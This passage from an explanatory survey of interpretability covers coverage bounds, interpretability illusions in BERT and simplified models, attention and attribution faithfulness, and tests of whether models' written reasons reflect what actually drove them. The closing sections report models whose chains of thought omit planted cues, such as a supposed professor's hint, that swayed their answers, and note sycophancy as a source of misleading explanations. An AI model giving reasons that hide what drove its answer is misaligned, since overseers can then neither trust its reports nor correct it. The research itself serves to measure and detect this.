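| Share of inputs unlike any tested | Bound after 300 perfect tests | Bound after 3,000 perfect tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| 20% | 20.8% | 20.1% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 50.0% |

She can't promise an error rate below 21%, though the actual rate may be much lower. If the explanation fails on one in ten of the unfamiliar inputs, its overall error rate is at most 2.8%. But she can't know how often it fails on them without testing some.

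Drawing the 300 inputs from the new use solves this. If the explanation correctly predicts what the model does on all of them, the bound is back to 1%. This works well for a hospital with a log of what its staff ask. It works less well for a developer whose customers have fifty uses, who would need 15,000 tests, and it can't work for a use that nobody has started. An explanation can also meet a bound on the average error and still fail for a rare group. If one patient in 200 has a tattoo around the mole, and the explanation fails for all such patients, there is a 22% chance that a random sample of 300 includes none of them.

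The hardest number to obtain is $u$, because somebody has to decide which inputs count as similar. Most people would see the paraphrases that GPT-2 small processed with different circuits as the same kind of input, so human judgement may put $u$ too low. The arithmetic experiments suggest an alternative, though it wasn't tested for this purpose. If an explanation describes a particular circuit, an analyst could count how often the new inputs leave that circuit inactive and treat those inputs as uncovered.

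*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) aims for a similar but more sophisticated guarantee. It uses a sparse autoencoder to build a simplified stand-in that predicts the language model's outputs, and certifies the stand-in with bounds from learning theory. Such bounds usually assume that new inputs come from the same source as the tested ones. Bounds that make this assumption don't cover the missing fifth either.

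### Explanations that failed on the next dataset

Several well-known experiments found that explanations often fail to hold up on new data, so the problem isn't limited to worst cases. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the individual units, or neurons, in the final layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They kept the network the same and looked at which ten sentences activated each neuron most strongly in different collections of text. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to ones about the meaning of songs. Someone who saw only those sentences would have called it a song-title neuron. But among passages from Wikipedia, it responded most strongly to sentences about historical events that began with a date, and in novels, to sentences about characters pulling things out of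 coats and briefcases.

Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the top-ten sets for neurons but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets, so they weren't simply imagining patterns. Yet the 25 neurons they examined each had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this largely to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of the network's internal space, and neighbouring sentences resemble one another, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common. Randomly chosen directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did.

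They advised testing an interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) tries to address the problem by drawing prompts from a mixture of many text collections and choosing neurons that predict one particular next word, because such neurons are more likely to behave consistently. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

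In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested another habit of interpretability researchers, simplifying a network and then explaining the simpler version. They trained small language models to close brackets in the right order, then compressed the signals that determine which parts of the input one layer draws on, from 32 dimensions to as few as four. On bracket patterns from the training data, the compressed model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the compressed model often made different predictions. The compressed signals still captured broad features, such as whether a bracket's nesting depth was odd or even, but had lost finer details that mattered for unfamiliar patterns.

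A simplified model can also lead people to overestimate the original. Another simplified version, which could look at only one earlier bracket at a time, did slightly better than the original on very deeply nested brackets.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the exercise with models that complete computer code. They trained the models on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The worst result came from simplifying one attention head (a unit that fetches information from earlier in the text) that helped to copy names used earlier in a program. The simplified model made the same prediction as the original on 75% of repeated names in Java and on as few as 61% in the other languages. The gap between languages was small for spaces and common keywords, which depend on nearby text, and there was no gap for Java code nested more deeply than the training code. The models were tiny, and the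 researchers simplified only one component at a time, so the exact gaps may not carry over to larger systems.

In both of these studies, the researchers knew what change to try. Adebayo and colleagues asked what happens when the user doesn't know what to try. They planted flaws in image classifiers by training them to associate a class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. For example, they added the tag to the training X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty, so the model learned to associate it with that age group. They counted a model as flawed only if adding the signal to other images switched the output to the associated class more than 85% of the time.

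When the researchers knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, heatmaps highlighted it. Blur was hard to detect even when they knew about it and chose blurred images. Heatmaps also produced false alarms, highlighting the tag when the model ignored it. The researchers used one method, guided backpropagation, to make heatmaps of tagged dog photographs and compared them with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, heatmaps scored 0.88 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.81 for a model that ignored it.

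They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1, "definitely not", to 5, "definitely". One group received a warning about possible misleading signals and the other did not. These were the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
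|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the flawed model, although all of them lowered its rating from 4 to 3. With a warning, only concept scores (the method that Lucieri and colleagues used on skin images) brought the rating below the midpoint. Individual ratings should be treated with caution, since people who had a warning but no explanation rated the flawed model above the sound one. This reliance on warnings is a problem for unplanned uses, because nobody has a list of flaws to suspect.

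Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the information is often there but people can't see it. They replaced the human with a trained classifier. For each planted signal, they built 100 flawed and 100 sound models, trained the classifier on explanations of 70 of each, and tested it on the rest. Guessing would have scored 50%. With heatmaps, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise. It did better with lists of influential training images, at 80% to 89%. However, it had trained on 70 models with exactly the same flaw, and an engineer looking for an unknown flaw has no such examples. The result therefore supports building better detectors for flaws that somebody has already thought of.

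At least one more recent tool kept working when the data changed. *Legible Failures* (2026) describes a probe that detects when a language model has mixed up which items belong together, such as which party has which obligation. The researchers fitted the probe once and did not refit it for later tests. It still outperformed the model's own confidence on all six models when they introduced new vocabulary, new distracting text or more interference. When they combined two of these changes, it did so on five of the six. All of these tests used variations of one known task, so they don't show that the probe would work on a different one.

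### One investigation for many uses, or a new explanation for each query

The case for investigating a model once rests on shared components and on automation. If a circuit for arithmetic serves invoices, drug doses and homework, then one study of it informs all three uses. Automation matters a great deal for coverage because nobody could inspect millions of features by hand. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an automated analysis in which one language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it. A second model then uses the description to predict whether the feature will be active in passages that the first model never saw. The researchers studied eight models and used this method to score the 100 most important features and 100 randomly chosen ones for each version of the autoencoder that they compared. As a check, they had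 two language models swap the roles of writer and examiner.

The check covers only the kinds of text found in the passages it uses. A description of neuron 221 as "questions about songs" might well pass on more questions from Quora and then fail on Wikipedia. Automation makes it easier to add more collections of text, but someone still has to think of including them. Current tools also recover only part of what goes on inside a model.

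Those who doubt that any catalogue can keep up can also point to the number of possible combinations. An analyst with tested descriptions of 1,000 concepts would still face 499,500 pairs, and running 300 tests on each would take about 150 million tests. Most pairs probably hold no surprises, but some do. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) examines what happens when familiar concepts appear together for the first time, as they often do when people type freely into a model. In one small example, the training data combined concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3. Sparse autoencoders failed to reconstruct the missing combination, even with the right answers to learn from. Linear probes also failed on new combinations when there were more concepts than dimensions to hold them.

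On balance, the evidence supports reusing an investigation's findings across the inputs and wordings that were sampled, but gives little support for applying them to others. A shared circuit is a good reason to expect an explanation to carry over to a new use, but the explanation still needs to be tested there.

An alternative to the catalogue is to produce a new explanation for every query. A feature attribution method can run on any input, and a general-purpose model will write reasons for any answer, including answers to questions that nobody foresaw. Attribution can take a lot of computation. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models*, point out that Shapley-value methods repeat their work for every case and often need many runs of the model. An exact calculation for a sentence of only 20 tokens would involve more than a million subsets of those tokens.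 Written reasons take very little computation by comparison, but Baxter and Germani note that they have disagreed significantly with more direct computational techniques, and separate evidence is needed to show whether they are faithful.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* gives an example of the same trade-off in a model's internals. Sparse coding works out separately for each input which concepts are present, instead of relying on a single encoder fitted in advance. It handled the new combination correctly in the small example, which the researchers could confirm because they had constructed the concepts themselves. Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a real language model, so there they could test only whether the method remained practical and brought other benefits at that scale.

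When each query gets a fresh explanation, the analyst therefore has to work out which queries the explanation method covers. If an attribution method identifies the right influence in 300 of 300 test cases, she can again claim an error rate of at most 1% on inputs like those. But the method also produces a heatmap or a paragraph for kinds of query she never tested, and these look just as finished as the others.

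## Testing attention maps and feature attributions against what the model does

Anyone with access to a model can test a heatmap by changing the highlighted part of the input and running the model again. Researchers have run many such tests on attention maps and feature attributions. The results depend heavily on the model and on what the reader wants to know about it.

### Why attention weights look like an explanation

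In the simplest networks with attention, an encoder first reads the text and turns each word $t$ into a list of numbers $h_t$, called a hidden state. The network gives each hidden state a relevance score $s_t$, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and mixes the hidden states in those proportions:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

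Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three words become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The final layer computes the output from the mixture $h_\alpha$ alone.

Attention weights look like shares of responsibility for the output, and they take no extra computation because the network produces them anyway. They may not measure responsibility, though, because they apply to hidden states, and in many networks each hidden state already contains information from the whole text. Suppose a model classifies a film review as negative and puts its largest weight on "waste". If the hidden states for "waste" and "was" carry the same strong negative signal, the network can divide the same total weight between the two words in any way without changing the output.

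### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested how often this happens. They trained networks to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. The encoder was usually a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions.

They first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, and the change in the output when they deleted the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, attention's average correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with deletion. On posts about hockey and baseball, it was only about 0.1 with either. When they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about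 0.65 on both datasets, which suggests that the BiLSTM's mixing of information across words had lowered it.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that neither gradients nor deletion gives the true importance of a word, and that a long tail of irrelevant words may lower $\tau$. However, the two measures generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention.

Next they changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. For each text, they searched for weights $\tilde{\alpha}$ as different as possible from the original ones that left the output almost the same:

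$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}} \; \text{distance}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}) - \hat{y}(\alpha)| \le 0.01$$

For question answering, the limit on the change in output was 0.05. In one negative review, the original attention weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", yet the output was 0.01 both times. Randomly shuffling the weights for that review typically changed the output by only 0.006. Alternative weights that barely changed the output were common across the datasets. The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. When a summary indicated diabetes, changing the weights changed the output, probably because a few words were enough to indicate the diagnosis.

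Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that nobody had produced a model that would compute the alternative weights. A network learns to compute its attention weights while it learns everything else. Jain and Wallace had disconnected that component and picked new weights separately for each text. This gave them a lot of freedom, because the average film review in their data has 179 words, so they could adjust 179 weights to produce a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation isn't false just because another one exists.

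They then checked whether the networks needed attention at all by setting all its weights equal. On two news and discussion tasks the accuracy score hardly changed (from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934), so those tasks are weak evidence about attention either way. They also retrained the networks from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the attention patterns varied considerably between runs, which makes the alternatives Jain and Wallace found for those patients less remarkable.

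To make the challenge fairer, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to imitate the original's outputs while keeping its attention as different as possible. On film reviews, its outputs differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average, although its attention patterns were very different. However, the patterns were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. They were also less useful in another test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter gave various sets of weights to a simple network that processes each word on its own and measured how well it did the task. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are lowered by both missed cases and false alarms.

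| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly pick out words that are useful for the task, but this doesn't show that those words produced the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation results and conceded that the imitating networks should worry anyone who wants attention to provide the only faithful explanation of a decision. The finding about imitating networks may not extend far beyond simple classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, a 2022 follow-up, tried to train such networks for question answering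 and sentence inference but did not obtain different attention patterns.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed items by setting their attention weights to zero, rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1, and running the final layer again. Their networks sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes. Removing the item with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, which is some evidence that attention weights reflect an item's influence. But in a network that weighted whole sentences, neither removal changed the decision for 84% to 90% of the texts, depending on the dataset.

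They also removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. In all 16 models whose encoders mixed words together, the texts where ranking by gradient changed the decision sooner outnumbered those where ranking by attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Some models kept their decision until most of the text was gone. In models with no such encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's result for encoders that process words separately.

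### Attention in large language models

The networks in the 2019 dispute were small, had one or two layers of attention, and did one job each. General-purpose language models are transformers, which have many attention heads, each with its own set of weights. GPT-2's smallest version has 144 heads and Llama-3.2-3B has 672, according to the model sizes in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026). Anyone drawing an attention map has to combine these sets of weights, and people often just average them.

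Average attention weights can mislead because transformers put a great deal of weight on the first token of a text. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) found that in passages of 4,096 tokens, the last token often gave more than half of its attention to the first in all but the two lowest layers. This large weight can still contribute little, because *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vector, the list of numbers that the weight multiplies, is unusually small. For example, a weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a weight of 0.05 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.10. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that this pattern is useful to the models, so better training is unlikely to remove it.

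*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared the times a model obeyed an instruction not to use a particular word with the times it didn't. The forbidden word received an average attention weight of 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed, and the words "do not" received 0.006 in both cases. An attention map would therefore have looked much the same whether or not the instruction worked. Dangal and Shakya forced several small models to attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation. The weights rose by 16% to 24%, but the models' predictions did not consistently improve. This evidence is thin because they ran the Llama models only twice each.

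Attention can do much better when researchers learn which heads to use. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, removed random parts of a model's input and recorded how much less likely its original answer became. They then fitted one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$, so that a weighted sum of attention would predict these effects:

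$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h} \, \alpha_{\ell h, i}$$

Here $\alpha_{\ell h, i}$ is the attention that the head gives to part $i$ of the input. In one example, a model read a match report and stated the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. Averaged attention gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, while the fitted scores were higher for tokens related to the answer.

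Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing further random parts of the input and checking whether the predicted effects had the same order as the real ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a reasoning model from the DeepSeek family, the fitted scores did about as well as methods that run dozens of removals for every answer. Plain averaging did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. Fitting the coefficients takes about 64,000 runs of the model but is done only once. Coefficients fitted on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as ones fitted for the specific task, which is encouraging for models with many uses. The method requires access to the attention weights, which outside users of a closed commercial model don't usually have.

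Gradients have also lost the advantage they had in 2019. *ICE* (2026) tested attention and gradient attributions on seven language models, from GPT-2 to more recent Llama and DeepSeek models. In 18 of 56 English tests that deleted words, the attributions did worse than chance. Most of these failures came from gradients, which gave the highest scores to small words such as articles at the start of a sentence. The faithfulness of the attributions did not correlate with how closely they resembled the highlights people would choose. Sun concludes that faithfulness varies with the task and the model, so a good result on one model can't replace a test on another.

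### What Integrated Gradients and SHAP compute

Two popular attribution methods compare the input with a *baseline*, a reference input such as a black image or a typical patient. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline $b$ to the input $x$, averages the slope of the output with respect to each feature along the way, and multiplies it by the distance that the feature travelled:

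$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - b_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

SHAP is based on Shapley values. It starts with baseline values for every feature and switches to the real values one feature at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in output when its value is switched, and SHAP averages this credit over all possible orders. In practice, software estimates the average from a sample.

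Suppose a model outputs 1 if a photograph shows both an ink ring and a ragged border, and 0 otherwise. If the features are added one at a time to a baseline with neither, the one added second gets all the credit, so each averages 0.5 over the two orders. In a second model that outputs 1 if either feature is present, the one added first gets all the credit, and each again averages 0.5. The attributions for a photograph with both features are therefore identical, but removing the ink ring drops the first model's output to 0 and leaves the second's at 1.

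### How one attribution can fit opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that ambiguity of this kind is unavoidable for a large class of methods. Their theorem covers any method with two properties. *Completeness* means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output on the baseline:

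$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

*Linearity* here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the same attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

An example with one feature shows the problem. Let $t$ be a loan applicant's savings in tens of thousands of pounds, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Model A outputs $t$. Model B outputs $3t$ up to 0.5 and $2 - t$ after that, so its output rises to 1.5 and then falls. Model C, added here for contrast, outputs $1 - t$ up to 0.5 and $t$ after that.

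| | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

With one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Integrated Gradients gives the same answer for Model B by multiplying each slope by the length of its interval and adding the results: $3 \times 0.5 + (-1) \times 0.5 = 1$. Models A and B therefore have the same attribution, yet saving a little more raises the applicant's score under A and lowers it under B. Model C responds to extra savings exactly as A does, but its attribution is zero.

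The attribution of 1 is correct in that the applicant's score would fall by 1 under either model if she had no savings. But she would be mistaken to use it to decide whether to save more. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a cancer study that made a similarly unsupported inference. Its researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain entry criteria for clinical trials had no effect on a measure of patients' survival, but Model C shows why a value of zero does not guarantee this.

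To state the result in general, Bilodeau and colleagues imagine someone who sees only the attribution and has to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the input, for instance "the output rises with savings" and "the output falls with savings". *Specificity* is her chance of accepting the rising description when it is true, and *sensitivity* is her chance of rejecting it when the falling one is true. Each is a worst case over all the models that fit the description. For any complete and linear method and any rule she might use,

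$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Flipping a coin scores 0.5 on both, and always answering "rises" scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Both strategies reach the limit without using the attribution, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee a better result.

The proof generalises the table. Whatever a model does near the input, its behaviour further away can be changed to give the attribution any chosen value. A model that rises near the input and one that falls there can therefore have the same attribution, so nobody can tell them apart from the attribution alone. This requires a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and a family of possible models rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour near the input with a function made of two straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but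 a family that contains only linear models doesn't.

"No better than random guessing" is therefore a claim about guarantees. It doesn't mean that half of all attributions point the wrong way, because training may produce networks much better behaved than Model B. But the user can't tell from the attribution whether her network is one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues also worked out an average case for simple curves of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. Under their conditions, the attribution and the slope had opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of the curves.

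### Results on real datasets

They then tested whether attributions were more reliable for networks trained on real data. They used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wine, and three standard collections of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and drew 20 test cases. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output was higher on average when the feature went up than when it went down, and whether the feature affected the output unusually strongly. Then they tried to predict both results from the attributions.

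SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input) did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

The image result is less serious than the table results because Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a feature. Changing one pixel barely affects most classifiers, and a doctor reading a heatmap looks at regions such as the ring. With the tables, people do ask whether raising a particular number would help. All of these networks were small, so the experiments don't show how often attributions fail on a large general-purpose model. The theorem still applies to such models when the input features are continuous, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for discrete features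 with more than a few possible values.

### Randomised networks and methods that disagree

Earlier work tested whether heatmaps depend on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and five colleagues replaced a trained image classifier's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards. A heatmap that explains what the network learned should then change beyond recognition. Plain gradients passed this test, but maps from guided backpropagation, which later raised false alarms about hospital tags, changed very little and resembled the output of an edge detector. The researchers also compared maps from properly trained networks with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels, which left nothing meaningful to learn.

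Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld replied in 2021, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, that some of these results may come from the choice of task. If the object fills the middle of every picture, a good map and a bad one will both highlight the middle. In 2023 Alexander Binder and colleagues pointed out that uninformative, noisy maps can easily pass the randomisation test because they change whenever anything does. They also showed that a network with randomised upper layers keeps some of its original structure, so a good map shouldn't change completely. A map that doesn't depend on the network's parameters still can't explain what the network learned, but passing the test is weak evidence that a map is right.

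Different attribution methods also produce different explanations of the same output. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named this "the disagreement problem" in 2022. They compared six methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed, for instance over which features were the most important. The data scientists they surveyed tended to resolve these disagreements with improvised rules of thumb.

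Later work suggests that many of these conflicts arise because the methods measure different things. For Model B, the gradient at 1 is −1, which correctly describes the effect of a small increase in savings, while Integrated Gradients gives +1, which correctly describes the difference from having no savings. With a baseline of 0.5 instead of 0, Integrated Gradients gives −0.5, so even its sign depends on the baseline. In practice, Bilodeau and colleagues found that a baseline of all zeros generally did worse than one set to each feature's minimum, and they saw no way to know in advance which would suit a task. They also cite a proof by Tessa Han and colleagues that methods based on altering the input always have some neighbourhood in which the attribution misdescribes the model. Taking a vote among six methods therefore makes little sense unless all six measure what the reader wants to know.

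### When attributions do inform

Every method that Bilodeau and colleagues compared recovers a linear model's behaviour exactly. They suspect that simple methods did better on tabular data because the networks trained on it were close to linear. Fitted attention scores may have worked for a similar reason. They rest on the assumption that the effects of removing several passages add up, and they predicted the effects of removals well, so the assumption must have been roughly right for the answers tested.

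Gradients are also reliable for very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient can perfectly separate models that respond noticeably to a feature from models that hardly respond. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even in such a small neighbourhood, because they still depend on what the model does near a distant baseline. Few practical questions are about changes that small, though. Wiping off a ring of ink and deleting a sentence from a prompt are both large changes.

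For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Suppose someone wants to know whether changing a feature by up to $\delta$ ever moves the output by $\varepsilon$ or more, and the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the feature. She tries $n$ random values in the range and reports an effect if she sees one. She never raises a false alarm, and her chance of detecting a real effect is at least

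$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, she has a 92% chance of success with five tries. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features she varies together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

That number comes from searching blindly for an effect of any shape. A doctor who wonders about the ink already knows which change to test, and can do so on her patient with one new photograph. An attribution map is then most useful for choosing which of the many possible changes to try. A map that often points to the wrong ones wastes her time, so it is worth measuring how often it points to the right ones.

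### A short test for any map

A hospital that wants to rely on heatmaps for its mole classifier could proceed as follows.

1. **State the behavioural question.** On photographs with ink near the mole, does removing the ink lower the score by at least 0.1?
2. **Predict from the map.** Before running anything, write down "yes" for each photograph where the ring is the most highlighted region and "no" for the rest.
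3. **Change the input.** Clean the skin, take a new photograph under the same conditions, and run the model again.
4. **Count the hits.** Compare the predictions with what the model did, and with the best guess that somebody could make without the map.

If the hospital pastes a black patch over the ring, the score may fall merely because the model has never seen a black patch, so the way the input is changed matters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by requiring a faithful attribution to predict, within a stated tolerance, the effects of changes that training prepared the model to handle. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining attention weights for much the same reason.

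Suppose the hospital tests 100 photographs, and removing the ink lowers the score in 30 of them. The map predicted 26 of those 30 and gave 8 false alarms among the other 70, so it was right 88 times. That is 18 more than the 70 correct predictions from always answering "no", meaning that the score won't drop. The map's sensitivity is 26/30, or 87%, and its specificity is 62/70, or 89%. Their sum is well above 100%, the most that guessing can achieve on average.

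With 100 photographs, the true hit rate could plausibly be between about 80% and 93%. The result applies only to photographs like these and to the question about ink, so a question about the mole's border would need a separate test.

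## Testing the reasons a model gives for its answers

The hospital could test its heatmap because the map highlighted something to change, the ring of ink. People can test a model's written reasons the same way, by changing a fact and running the model again, but only if the reasons imply what the model should answer after the change.

### Reasons that fit every outcome

In an invented case, a lender's language model refuses a loan and the applicant asks why. Here are two possible replies:

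- "We looked carefully at your overall financial profile, and the application was not strong enough at this time."
- "Your debt payments take up 45% of your income, and we lend only below 40%. Nothing else counted against you."

The lender can change one fact at a time and work out what each reply implies.

| Change to the application | Implied by the vague reply | Implied by the specific reply |
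|---|---|---|
| Debt payments fall to 35% of income | Nothing | Approval |
| Savings double | Nothing | Refusal |
| The applicant has a different postcode | Nothing | Refusal |

Suppose the model approves the first application, refuses the second and approves the third. The specific reply was wrong about the postcode, and the lender now knows that the address counted against the applicant. The vague reply fits these results and any others, so no test can count against it. For the same reason it gives the reader no information about the model, although lay readers may find it the more convincing of the two. (A reply such as "your debts are too high" falls in between. It implies approval for someone with no debts but leaves open whether 42% would be low enough.)

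Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this idea into a measurement. Let $h_e(x')$ be the output that a reader of explanation $e$ would infer for a changed input $x'$, and let $C^*$ be the set of changed inputs for which she can infer one at all. If $o_{x'}$ is what the model really does, the explanation's *precision* is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|} \sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h_e(x') = o_{x'}]$$

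The specific reply scores 2/3. The vague reply gets no score because $C^*$ is empty. An explanation could score 100% by implying a single safe prediction, so Chen and colleagues also measure *generality*, which is higher when the inputs in $C^*$ differ more from one another.

### Why fluent reasons can miss the cause

A language model learns to write by predicting the next word of human text, which includes many explanations of human decisions. When someone asks why it gave an answer, it generates the reply as it does any other text, based on the question and its earlier answer. This procedure does not require the reply to describe the activations that produced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes such reasons as unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, and lists sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, as one source of coherent but misleading explanations.

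*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a test in which a model received 20 small datasets, each with two features, and had to give predictions and the rule behind them. In six cases, both the predictions and the stated rule roughly matched the pattern in the data. In ten, neither did. In the other four, the predictions largely fitted the data but the rule didn't, so the stated rule, though plausible, probably didn't produce the predictions.

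A chain of thought comes before the answer but doesn't necessarily cause it, as Lanham and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The question alone may have settled the answer before the model wrote a word. Coming first makes a chain of thought seem safer than reasons written afterwards. Chen and colleagues expected chains of thought to be more precise than later reasons but found no clear difference. On yes/no questions that take several steps of factual reasoning, GPT-4's chains of thought scored 81.1% and its later reasons 83.9%. When it had to pick the better of two replies to an online post, its chains of thought scored 93.0% and its later reasons 91.5%.

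### Planting a cue

Researchers can get around this problem by adding something to the question that changes the answer. They then know one thing that influenced the model and can check whether its reasons mention it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 and found that hints, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert, changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied the test to 12 reasoning models, which developers have trained to write long chains of thought. The test has four steps.

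1. **Ask the plain question.** Young used 498 multiple-choice questions, from school subjects to graduate science, and recorded each model's answer.
2. **Ask again with a cue that points to a wrong option.** One cue was "A Stanford professor who is an expert in [subject] believes the answer is [target]". Others claimed that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation, or that it came from an answer key that somebody had accessed without permission.
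3. **Keep the runs in which the model switched to the cued option.** For the cues written as text, there were 10,276.
4. **Check the chain of thought for the cue.** Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on it.

The score is the share of switched runs in which the judge found the cue. It was 69.7% overall. The table gives results for eight of the models, along with a cruder count of how often words related to the cue appeared in the chain of thought and in the final answer.

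| Model | Judge found the cue in the reasoning | Cue words in the reasoning | Cue words in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
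| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

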